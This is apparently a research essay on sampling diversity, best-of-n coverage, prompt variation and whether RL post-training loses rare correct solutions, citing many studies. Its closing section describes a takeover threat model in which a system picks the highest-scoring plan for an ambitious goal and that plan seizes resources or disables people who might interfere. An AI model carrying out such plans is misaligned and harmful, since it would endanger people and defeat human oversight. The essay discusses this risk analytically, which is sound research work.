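The last column shows that varying the prompt hurts when the user already knows which prompt is best, because draws from other prompts are partly wasted. If a share w of the prompts is as good as the best one, though, varying the prompt requires at most about 1/w times as many draws, which is twice as many in this example. Testing prompts first is usually not worthwhile for a single hard problem with a perfect scorer, because the first success ends the search. It makes more sense when there are many similar problems to solve.

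The same reasoning applies to graded scores. Suppose the average score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points around 50, and scores within each prompt have a standard deviation of 4. If both distributions are normal, draws that each use a new prompt have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The best of 100 such draws averages 62.5 points, compared with 60 when all 100 use one random prompt. But a user who already knew the best of ten prompts would average almost 65 by using it for all 100 draws, and using a new prompt for each draw would match that approach only if both used hundreds of thousands of draws.

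### Code and mathematics

Programming offers the most direct tests, because a program either passes or fails. DeepMind's AlphaCode, released in 2022, is an early large-scale example. It generated millions of candidate programs per problem in Python and C++, according to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), so the samples came from more than one version of the task. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that filtering and clustering reduced the candidates to a small set, and that the system performed at about the level of the median human competitor. The clustering grouped programs by behavior, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), which helps keep near-duplicates from using up several submissions. The performance result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much using two languages contributed.

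PlanSearch varies the approach to the problem. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), the model first writes a varied set of observations about a problem, combines them into plans, and then turns the plans into programs. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the competitive programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, coverage at 200 programs was 77.0%, compared with 60.6% for repeated sampling and 41.4% for a single draw. PlanSearch uses more compute than repeated sampling for the same number of programs, since it also generates the observations and plans. The diversity of the generated ideas predicted how much a search method would gain.

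Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested simpler variations in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*. In one method, a model proposes ideas for solving the problem, and the prompt for each draw includes one of them. GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one right answer.

| Benchmark | Same prompt | Own ideas | Ideas from GPT-3.5-turbo | Ideas from four models |
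|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 78.5 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| MATH | 73.0 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| HumanEval | 90.9 | 93.3 | 92.1 | 95.1 |

The MMLU-Pro result is weak evidence. Its questions have up to ten options, so 100 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one, and coverage can rise just because the wrong guesses become more varied. HumanEval is harder to pass by luck, but the model's own ideas added only four problems out of 164. The last column also includes knowledge from other models, and generating ideas takes extra compute in every case.

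Fixed instructions avoid most of that overhead. On the programming benchmark MBPP, giving each draw an instruction from a prepared pool of problem-solving strategies raised coverage at 100 draws from 82.1% to 89.9%. Assigning the model a role, such as "mentor" or "innovator", gave 82.6%, and adding a passage from the nonsense poem *Jabberwocky* gave 81.6%. So to raise coverage much, a change to the prompt has to affect how the model tackles the problem.

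Part of the MBPP gain could come from the instructions being good advice, which would help even if every draw used the same one. A test on HumanEval with GPT-3.5-turbo's ideas better separates this effect from the effect of variety. Wang and colleagues compared 1, 50 and 100 different ideas, and the single idea gave noticeably lower coverage. The mixture argument predicts this, because with one idea every draw depends on whether that idea is good.

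They also prove a version of the argument. The proof assumes that changing the prompt changes the chance of failure on every solvable problem, and that no prompt does much worse than the default over the whole benchmark. In other words, the prompts should be about equally good overall but good at different problems. Varying the prompt then lowers the failure rate, excluding problems that no prompt can solve, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of draws, compared with using only the default prompt.

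The experiments on relevance fit these assumptions. With 40 draws per problem, ideas about the problem helped most. Unrelated ideas, such as flavour suggestions for baking, did not help and can make answers worse. Repeating the question word for word did not help either, since it hardly changes the answers.

Varying the prompt also helped more than changing the temperature alone. On HumanEval, the best coverage with varied instructions was 2.6% higher than the best from plain sampling at any of five temperatures, a gain of about four problems. With varied ideas, it was 1.3% higher, or about two problems.

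Coverage assumes a scorer that always recognizes a right answer. When a vote among the answers replaced that scorer, varying the prompt did not consistently improve results on MATH, because a vote improves only if the right answer becomes the most common one. Varying the prompt still helped when GPT-4o-mini scored its own answers. But that test counted a math problem as solved if any of the ten highest-scored answers was right, so someone who keeps only the top answer may gain less.

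### Other languages

A user can also translate the prompt. In *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question in English, Chinese and Japanese, tell it each time that it is an assistant who speaks the language of the question, and translate the answers back into English. An enhanced version adds a name, a birthplace and a favourite food.

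In one experiment, GPT-4o had to say whether it agreed with contested statements about social norms, such as "You should not feel obligated to go to your family reunions". Each prompt included two reasons for agreeing and two for disagreeing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the entropy of three answers was 0.08 with rephrased English prompts, 0.16 at a temperature of 1.3, 0.17 with random personas and 0.30 with enhanced multilingual prompts. The gain was smaller when the model had to name people in various professions, where the entropy of their nationalities, ethnicities and regions rose from 0.32 to 0.42 with basic multilingual prompts and to 0.39 with enhanced ones.

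These figures measure variety, not the quality of the best answer. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by around 5% for GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers also checked whether the people the model named existed and had the right profession. With a prompt in Chinese, 92 of 105 Chinese names passed, compared with 77 when an English prompt told the model that it spoke Chinese. The language itself therefore seems to give access to knowledge that a cultural cue in English doesn't.

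*Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (2025) measures coverage on the science benchmark GPQA. With 17 answers per question, at least one was right more often when the prompts were in different languages than when an English prompt was repeated or paraphrased. But GPQA questions have four options, so 17 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. The higher coverage could therefore come from better reasoning in some languages, or just from more varied answers that include the right option by chance.

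### Several answers in one response

A user can ask for several answers in one response instead of writing many prompts. The model then generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them.

The benefit of avoiding repeats has a limit. In the earlier example, a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and 1,000 others with probability 0.0001 each. Five independent draws include a particular rare answer 0.05% of the time. If the model instead lists five different answers and keeps the same relative probabilities, the common answer takes one place in almost every list, and the rare ones share the other four. A particular rare answer then appears in 0.4% of lists, eight times as often. Longer lists can bring the gain close to tenfold but no further, because removing an answer with probability 0.9 makes the others at most ten times as likely. Real lists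 may do better or worse, since earlier answers also influence what the later ones are about.

The coverage formula applies to whole lists, because answers in the same list depend on one another. If one list contains the target with probability P, m independently sampled lists contain it at least once with probability 1 − (1−P)ᵐ. For 200 lists of five answers, m is therefore 200, not 1,000. If every list has the same five jokes, a thousand lists contain only five different jokes.

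*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested whether 11 models could produce random numbers from stated distributions. When the models produced one number per call, 10 of them failed every statistical test. When they produced many numbers in one response, they passed some tests, which the paper attributes to the influence of earlier numbers on later ones.

Verbalized sampling adds probabilities to the list. Zhang and colleagues presented it at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference as a way around typicality bias. A standard prompt asks for five responses drawn at random from the full distribution, each with its probability. Another version asks only for responses with probabilities below a threshold, such as 0.10. The idea is that even a model that always gives its most typical response will give varied answers when asked for a distribution, because a typical list of jokes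 contains different jokes.

In the main test, about ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote 30 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. The table gives the average embedding distance as a percentage.

| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per call | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers per call | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

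Verbalized sampling, which asks the model for a list of responses with their probabilities, produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting. Most of the gain came from asking for a list. Adding probabilities accounted for about a third of the gain for poems, two-fifths for stories and a tenth for jokes. Human raters also scored how dissimilar pairs of responses were, on a scale of 1 to 4. They gave jokes 1.83 with direct prompting, 2.93 with lists and 3.01 with lists and probabilities. For stories, lists barely raised the rating, from 2.74 to 2.76, and adding probabilities raised it to 3.06.

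None of these scores measures whether the best answer improved. Under the standard prompt, average quality, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell by 2.7 points for larger models and 4.3 for smaller ones. If the scores are roughly normal and the answers roughly independent, the best of 30 improves despite a 2.7-point drop in the average only if the standard deviation rises by more than about 1.3 points. More elaborate versions of the prompt avoided most or all of the loss. One had the model reason first, and another asked for further answers over several turns, which raised average quality by 5 points for larger models.

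Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the variety was useful for training. They had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each method and fine-tuned small models on them. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 40.7% on three benchmarks before training, 34.5% after training on directly prompted questions, 42.1% with lists and 45.5% with verbalized sampling. The result shows a practical benefit for making training data rather than for finding a single best answer.

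Later comparisons are less favourable to asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured the share of valid answers a model found. With up to 100 answers, Llama 8B found 92.4% when simply asked for all the answers and 93.8% when also asked for probabilities, while GPT-4o's share fell from 92.8% to 87.2%. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that plain lists often beat verbalized sampling and other earlier methods once they tuned the list length and allowed up to 512 answers per prompt.

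### Stated probabilities and actual frequencies

The model generates the probabilities in these lists as text, and they need not match how often it would give each answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o was asked to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 calls, but when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. Over five tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 for separate draws and 0.03 for descriptions. None of six changes to the prompt, including naming the bias and asking for step-by-step reasoning, brought the distance for separate draws below 0.43.

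The probabilities a model states may be closer to how often an answer appears in text than to how often the model gives that answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Direct prompts mostly produced California and Texas. An answer with a stated probability of 1% could therefore appear in far fewer than 1% of responses to a direct prompt, so the stated probability should not be used in the coverage formula.

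The difference matters for researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents. On 100 opinion questions, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found an average distance of 0.46 between human answers and those of GPT-4o playing 100 personas. Asking the model once for the whole distribution of answers reduced this to 0.22. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the question for each call reduced the error by 21%, so incidental changes to the prompt recovered part of the lost variety.

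### Random strings and dice

A collapsed model puts nearly all its probability on one option at the decisive token, but it may still be quite uncertain when it writes a string of random characters. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) uses this uncertainty by prompting the model to write a random string and then base its choice on that string. For example, the model might add up the character codes and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options.

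Adding up the codes of many characters cancels much of their bias. Suppose the model picks between two options by whether the sum is odd or even. If each character independently has a 90% chance of having an odd code, the sum of 20 characters is odd with a probability within 0.6 percentage points of one half. Misaki and Akiba prove a general bound of this kind for independent characters. They also prove one for characters that depend on one another, provided that each remains somewhat unpredictable given the earlier ones and the model uses a suitable hash function. If the model always writes the same string, any calculation on that string gives the same choice every time.

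The method worked well for stated distributions. When asked to choose heads with 30% probability and tails with 70%, GPT-4o had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.117 from the target, the same as if it had answered "tails" every time. With a random string, the divergence fell to 0.010, compared with 0.002 for a standard pseudo-random number generator. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came closer, at 0.0015, which is within the generator's normal variation.

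Open-ended requests showed a smaller advantage. DeepSeek-R1 gave eight answers to each of *NoveltyBench*'s 100 curated prompts, with these results:

| Method | Distinct answers out of 8 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request for variety, temperature 0.6 | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| Temperature 1 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Random string, temperature 0.6 | 6.19 | 5.92 |

The random string gave the most distinct answers, but raising the temperature to 1 did slightly better on utility, which also accounts for quality. Misaki and Akiba say the method is not effective for tasks with a single right answer, such as mathematics problems. The method makes the model follow a distribution over options it can already list, which doesn't help if the right approach is not among them.

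Gacha Decoding uses an external random generator to vary a model's answers. The model first names the decisions that will shape an answer, such as a story's setting and narrator. It then lists options for each decision in turn, and the generator picks one with equal probability. Each list takes the earlier choices into account, so a story set in ancient Rome can lead to options that would never appear in a general list of plots. Ten options at each of five decisions allow 100,000 combinations. Because the generator makes the choices, the answers vary even if the model always writes its most likely token.

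Geng and colleagues tested prompt variation on recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. On open-ended chat requests, 256 answers from Opus 4.8 with varied prompts were 7.1 times as diverse as directly sampled answers, measured by Vendi score among answers of acceptable quality. About 55 answers from varied prompts matched the diversity of 256 listed answers. With varied prompts, diversity rose as models got better at following instructions, whereas with direct sampling it stagnated or fell.

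Those 55 answers may not take less compute, because the model has to write several lists of options and several plans before each one. The comparison is also limited as evidence about best-of-n, because it counts every answer whose quality is above 95% of the direct-sampling average for that prompt, so an outstanding answer adds no more than one that barely passes.

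## Whether the tail is lost or moved

Post-training can leave an output possible in theory but too rare to find, and the threshold for "too rare" depends on how many samples a user can draw.

### A test that depends on the budget

Let N be the largest number of draws anyone would make. A target, such as the correct proofs of a theorem, is within reach if its probability is at least about 3/N, because N draws then have a 95% chance of hitting it. Training has lost the target if it was within reach before and is out of reach afterwards. The tail has moved if training has made some outputs rare and some previously rare outputs common. One training run can do both, for different targets.

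With a budget of a million draws, a target whose probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 is not lost in this sense. The user needs about a hundred times as many draws to find it, but the budget is still large enough. If the probability falls to 1 in a billion, the target is lost, because a million draws will almost certainly miss it.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) apply a test of this kind to individual questions. They draw the same number of answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning, then count the questions that both versions solve, that only one solves, and that neither solves. Totals can hide changes in which questions a model solves. On one part of the LiveBench benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 12 questions before training and 12 after, but only 10 were solved both times.

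Counting solved questions misses some losses. If a model stops producing an unusual proof after post-training but still produces the standard one, the question counts as solved both before and after.

### Why coverage curves cross

Suppose a base model solves each problem in a benchmark 1% of the time, while a tuned version solves 80% of the problems half the time and never solves the rest.

| Draws | Base model solves | Tuned model solves |
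|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 79.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 80% |

The base model overtakes the tuned one at 161 draws. As with temperature, the curves could not cross if there were only one problem. So if a tuned model leads at one draw and trails at 1,000, training must have raised the success rate on some problems and lowered it on others.

We can't tell from the crossing how far the lowered rates fell. If the tuned model solved each remaining problem once in a million draws instead of never, its coverage at 1,000 draws would be 80.02%, which no experiment could distinguish from 80%. At ten million draws, it would solve practically every problem.

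A user with access to both models can also split the draws between them. Coverage in this example is 99.9% with 500 draws from each model and 79% with five from each. As with two prompts, an even split at most doubles the number of draws needed.

### What the average loss misses

Chen and colleagues define the coverage profile as the share of reference outputs that a model makes at least N times less likely than the reference does. It captures the difference between these two models, which the average loss does not capture. The average loss equals the KL divergence of the reference from the model plus a constant that depends on the reference.

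To apply both to the example, suppose that each problem has a single right answer, which the reference always gives, and change "never" to "once in a billion draws" so that the average stays finite. The model's shortfall, meaning the reference's probability for the right answer divided by the model's, is then one divided by the success rate. It is 100 on every problem for the base model. For the tuned model it is 2 on 80% of the problems and a billion on the rest. The KL divergence is 4.6 for the base model and 4.7 for the tuned one, so by this measure they are almost equally good. Their coverage profiles, where lower is better, are very different:

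| N | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 20% |

With a reliable scorer and on the order of N draws, best-of-n fails on roughly this share of the problems. The profile therefore correctly ranks the tuned model higher for ten draws and the base model higher for 1,000. An average cannot do this because it does not distinguish a moderate shortfall on every problem from a very large one on a few. A billionfold shortfall on a fifth of the problems adds as much to the KL divergence as a 63-fold shortfall on all of them, but 1,000 draws make up for only the 63-fold shortfall.

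Predictions based on the average can be far too pessimistic as a result. Chen and colleagues use the KL divergence alone to derive a budget of about e^(KL/ε) draws for a failure rate of ε. For the example's base model and a 5% failure rate, this gives about 10⁴⁰ draws, although 300 are enough.

The paper's simplest case shows how a trained model can have a poor KL divergence but a good coverage profile. Suppose an output makes up 0.1% of the data distribution, and a training sample of 500 happens not to contain it. The model that best fits the sample gives this output zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite. But the model has lost only 0.1% of the data distribution, so the coverage profile is 0.1% for every N above about 1. The paper also proposes choosing between training checkpoints by a tournament that compares estimates of coverage. In its graph-reasoning experiment, the tournament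 picked checkpoints with better pass@N than those with the lowest KL divergence.

### Base models at large numbers of draws

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for crossings. It compared Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using six benchmarks and either 128 or 1,024 draws per problem. The trained models led at one draw, but the base models caught up and passed them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of draws. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 draws. Programming and visual problems gave similar curves, although the starting models there had already had some post-training.

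The lists of solved problems give little evidence that training lets a model solve new problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a set of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model had not.

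Yue and colleagues also followed one training run on problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 draw | Training problems, 256 draws | Test problems, 1 draw | Test problems, 256 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
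| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the test problems, the first 150 steps raised single-draw accuracy by 15 points and lowered coverage by less than one. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by only 3 points and lowered coverage by more than 4. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers the explanation that after a model has solved a problem even once, further training on it adds almost nothing to coverage at large n and can do harm.

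These data do not support the conclusion that base models always do better at large n. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three matched or slightly outperformed the base model on the Omni-MATH test problems at 256 draws, and all six outperformed it on MATH500.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model. For two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. Perplexity is e to the power of the average negative log-probability per token, so more likely text has lower perplexity. But averaging over a long answer can hide a single improbable token. In a 1,000-token answer, one token with a log-probability of −16 raises the perplexity by only 1.6%, yet the base model would sample that token once in about nine million draws.

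### Coverage after imitation

Supervised fine-tuning can have the same effect. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B for ten passes over 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems. They estimated each test problem's success rate from 100 answers. Single-draw accuracy rose throughout training, while coverage at 4 and 32 draws peaked much earlier and then fell. The answers to a given problem converged on a single line of reasoning, and success rates moved towards 0 and 1.

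That split is enough to lower coverage. If a model solves every problem half the time, ten draws solve 99.9% of them. If it solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, its single-draw accuracy is the same, but ten draws solve only 70% of all the problems.

Some of the shortfall at small n comes from repeated answers, not missing ones. Dang and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuned Gemma's four most probable distinct answers to a GSM8K problem included the right one 83% of the time. Four ordinary draws included it 67% of the time. More draws, or a sampler that avoided repeats, would recover that difference.

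They also found that averaging the weights of a late version of the model with those of an early one, which takes little compute, recovered almost all the lost coverage. The averaged model was also more accurate on a single draw. Raising the late version's temperature never achieved as much.

In other experiments, imitation did not reduce coverage. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 114,000 worked solutions from a strong reasoning model, coverage grew more slowly than accuracy but did not fall. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, and drew 256 answers to each test question. Fine-tuning kept or raised coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, DAPO beat fine-tuning at one draw (41% against 36%) but trailed it at 256 (55% against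 67%, with the base model at 63%). Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, ran a similar comparison from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 3,000 new problems and 4,096 draws for each. All four models trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at about 200 draws and stayed behind, while the fine-tuned model was ahead at every number of draws.

The most likely reason for the difference is again the breadth of the examples. Solutions from a stronger model can contain approaches that the student rarely used, whereas reinforcement learning trains the model only on its own answers.

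*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes that reinforcement learning causes a collapse, because coverage at 5 and 10 draws mostly rose with accuracy. But the crossings reported elsewhere occur at tens or hundreds of draws, so ten draws are too few to settle whether it does.

### What ProRL gained and lost

Liu and colleagues introduced ProRL in 2025 as evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to solve, if it continues for long enough. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. To keep the training from collapsing, they used a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model. Four of ProRL's developers later joined Wu and colleagues in testing it with up to 16,384 draws per question. The outcome depended on the task:

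| Task | Draws | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93% | 83% |

On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of draws. Across all the benchmarks, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model did not, and failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

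Chance accounts for some of these changes. If a model's success rate on a question were 1 in 8,192 both before and after training, there would be a 46% chance that exactly one of the two sets of 8,192 draws contained a success. But if training changed nothing, chance would add equally to gains and losses, and 175 to 48 is far too lopsided for that. Larger models changed less. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same comparison gained 8 questions and lost 23, while solving more than 2,400 both before and after training.

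The gains could come from greater reliability at familiar steps rather than from new methods. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution falls exponentially with its length. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million draws. Raising the success rate of each step to 80% makes that about 1 in 87, so the model can now find solutions that it almost never found before.

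The overtraining paper likewise found that some problems with no success in 256 draws became solvable during training, while others stopped being solvable. Selection inflates the number of newly solvable problems, because a problem with a success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of no success in 256 draws and a 40% chance of at least one in the next 256, even if the model has not changed. A second experiment avoids this bias. When the model learned only from problems it had failed eight times out of eight, its coverage at 256 draws rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both 1 and 256 draws for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, but its method includes hints from a teacher, so the new solutions did not come from reinforcement learning alone.

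### Which crossings hold up

Coverage estimates at neighbouring values of n come from the same answers, so a curve that dips slightly below another may do so along its whole length by chance. Yang built a test that requires clear evidence of both an early lead and a later deficit, and that corrects for checking many values of n. Yang re-tested four checkpoints from Yue and colleagues' study. The coverage curves of all four appeared to cross those of their base models, at between 25 and 74 draws. Only one checkpoint passed the test, narrowly, and it no longer passed after correction for the number of models tested.

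A failed test is weak evidence against a crossing, because with 1,000 problems and 256 draws each, the test had only about a 14% chance of confirming a crossing like the one ProRL seemed to show. Adding problems would raise that chance much more than adding draws per problem, because the loss comes from a few problems.

Limits on answer length can also create or hide a crossing, because the software counts unfinished answers as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 31% of the answers from ProRL's starting model reached the limit before finishing, compared with 12% of those from DeepScaleR, another model trained from the same starting model. The curves did not cross at that limit, but they crossed when it was 32,000 tokens, and the crossing passed the test.

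Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data, and sampled 128 answers to each problem at the higher limit. The table shows each trained model's lead over its starting model, in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at 1 draw | Lead at 128 draws | 95% interval for the first deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 11 to 61 draws |
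| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 12 to 63 draws |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no deficit found |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no clear deficit |

Crossings are real, then, but they are smaller than the early plots suggested, and some models do not cross within the range tested.

In the same data, the starting model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 draws each. After ProRL, it solved one of them in 105 draws and the other in none. Splitting the draws into two halves gave the same result, so this was not luck. On average, training helped on hard problems. Among problems that a starting model had solved only once in 128 or 256 draws, those that did not collapse became two to seven times easier at the median. But 2% to 3% of the problems the starting model could solve fell to zero observed successes, and these account for the whole deficit.

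On these problems, the trained model nearly always finished its answer but kept giving the same wrong one, often the starting model's most common mistake. Even when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from, it still failed on most of the problems. This is the best evidence that some targets are lost for practical purposes, though zero successes in 128 draws shows only that the success rate is below about 2.3%. For most hard problems, the tail has moved in the user's favour. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also locates the losses among problems with rare correct answers, where repeated sampling is most useful.

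### Lucky guesses, temperature and memorised problems

On an AIME problem, 256 random guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time, and 1,024 would include it 64% of the time. Guessing favours the model whose answers are more scattered, usually the base model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts a correct answer only if another language model also accepts its reasoning. This stricter count shifted the comparison towards the trained model, although the trained model still showed no improvement on Minerva.

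Yue and colleagues checked some reasoning by hand, using GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one right answer with sound reasoning on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Lucky guesses therefore explain few of the base model's successes on GSM8K, but the AIME sample is too small to conclude much from. Programs are hard to guess because they have to pass a set of test cases. The evidence on programming conflicts. Yue and colleagues found crossings, while Yang found none that passed the test for two models on two programming benchmarks with up to 64 draws.

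*Beyond Pass@k* proposes counting only problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its draws. In the crossing example, with τ at 10%, the base model would score zero and the tuned model 80%. This measures reliability, which is what most users want, but by design it leaves out the tail, which matters to someone who has a proof checker and needs only one success.

Lower temperature does not explain the crossings either. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. The trained model's coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that a trained model had higher coverage at 256 draws with a temperature of 0.6 than with 0.4 or 0.8.

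I think the sampling temperature and probability cutoff deserve more attention. All three studies used a temperature of 0.6 and then kept only the top tokens that made up 95% of the probability. Suppose a model is split 86% to 14% between two tokens. At a temperature of 0.6, the split becomes 95.4% to 4.6%, and the cutoff then removes the less likely token, along with every solution that depends on it. At a temperature of 1 with no cutoff, the model would choose that token 14% of the time. Some of the solutions that seem lost may therefore be easy to find with a different sampler, so a fair test of the tail would use the model's full distribution.

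Memorisation is harder to rule out. Yang removed overlaps with DeepScaleR's training set, and Zhang and colleagues removed AIME problems from 2022 and 2023 from their training data, but neither step shows what the base models saw in pretraining. A base model that has partly memorised a published answer could produce it occasionally without being able to solve the problem, which would make its tail look longer than it is.

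### Base-model answers by sampling alone

Karan and Du's sampler, from *Reasoning with Sampling*, writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it makes ten attempts to rewrite the text, each from a random earlier position. It tends to keep rewrites that are more likely under the base model, using a rule that would, if run long enough, sample from the base distribution sharpened with γ = 4. The table gives single-answer accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent.

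| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Their sampler | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Trained with GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, lowering the temperature gave two-thirds of the gain from GRPO. The sampler added another 5.8 points but generated nearly nine times as many tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) obtained similar accuracy with a sampler that was 7 to 40 times faster. These results suggest that many of the trained model's typical answers were already common in the base model. They provide little evidence about rare solutions because they concern the bulk of the distribution.

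The gains also shrink on harder problems. For Qwen3-4B on MATH500, Zhang and colleagues found that Karan and Du's sampler recovered 18% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Over eight runs, it solved 400 problems, while ordinary sampling solved 408. On AIME it gave no consistent improvement, and more of its answers ended in repetition or without a result.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two models within each answer. At every step, their program compares the token that the base model finds most likely with the trained model's favourite. If they differ, which happens about 4% of the time, it uses the trained model's token, and otherwise it samples from the base model. On 120 AIME problems, the percentages solved were:

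| Qwen3-4B | 1 draw | 16 draws | 128 draws | 256 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Combination | 19.0 | 41.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

With one draw, the combination is almost as accurate as the trained model, and with 256 draws it solves more problems. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. A model can therefore keep most of the accuracy that reinforcement learning adds without losing coverage. At 256 draws, the combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Guessing may contribute to both leads, and the combination requires running two models for every token.

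## What this implies for selecting extreme plans

On mathematics problems, post-training made most rare solutions easier to find but made a few too rare to find in practice. A long-running argument about AI risk holds that if a system generates many plans for an ambitious goal and carries out the one with the highest score, that plan could be to seize resources or disable anyone who might interfere. Post-training might likewise make such plans easier or harder to find.

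### Bensinger's argument and Turner's reply

Rob Bensinger made the pessimistic case in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He imagines drawing a random plan from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He argues that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, because plans for such hard goals are more likely to work if they also gather resources and remove threats. People are potential threats, and their bodies and food are resources. On this view, the danger comes from the task, regardless of what kind of system writes the plan.

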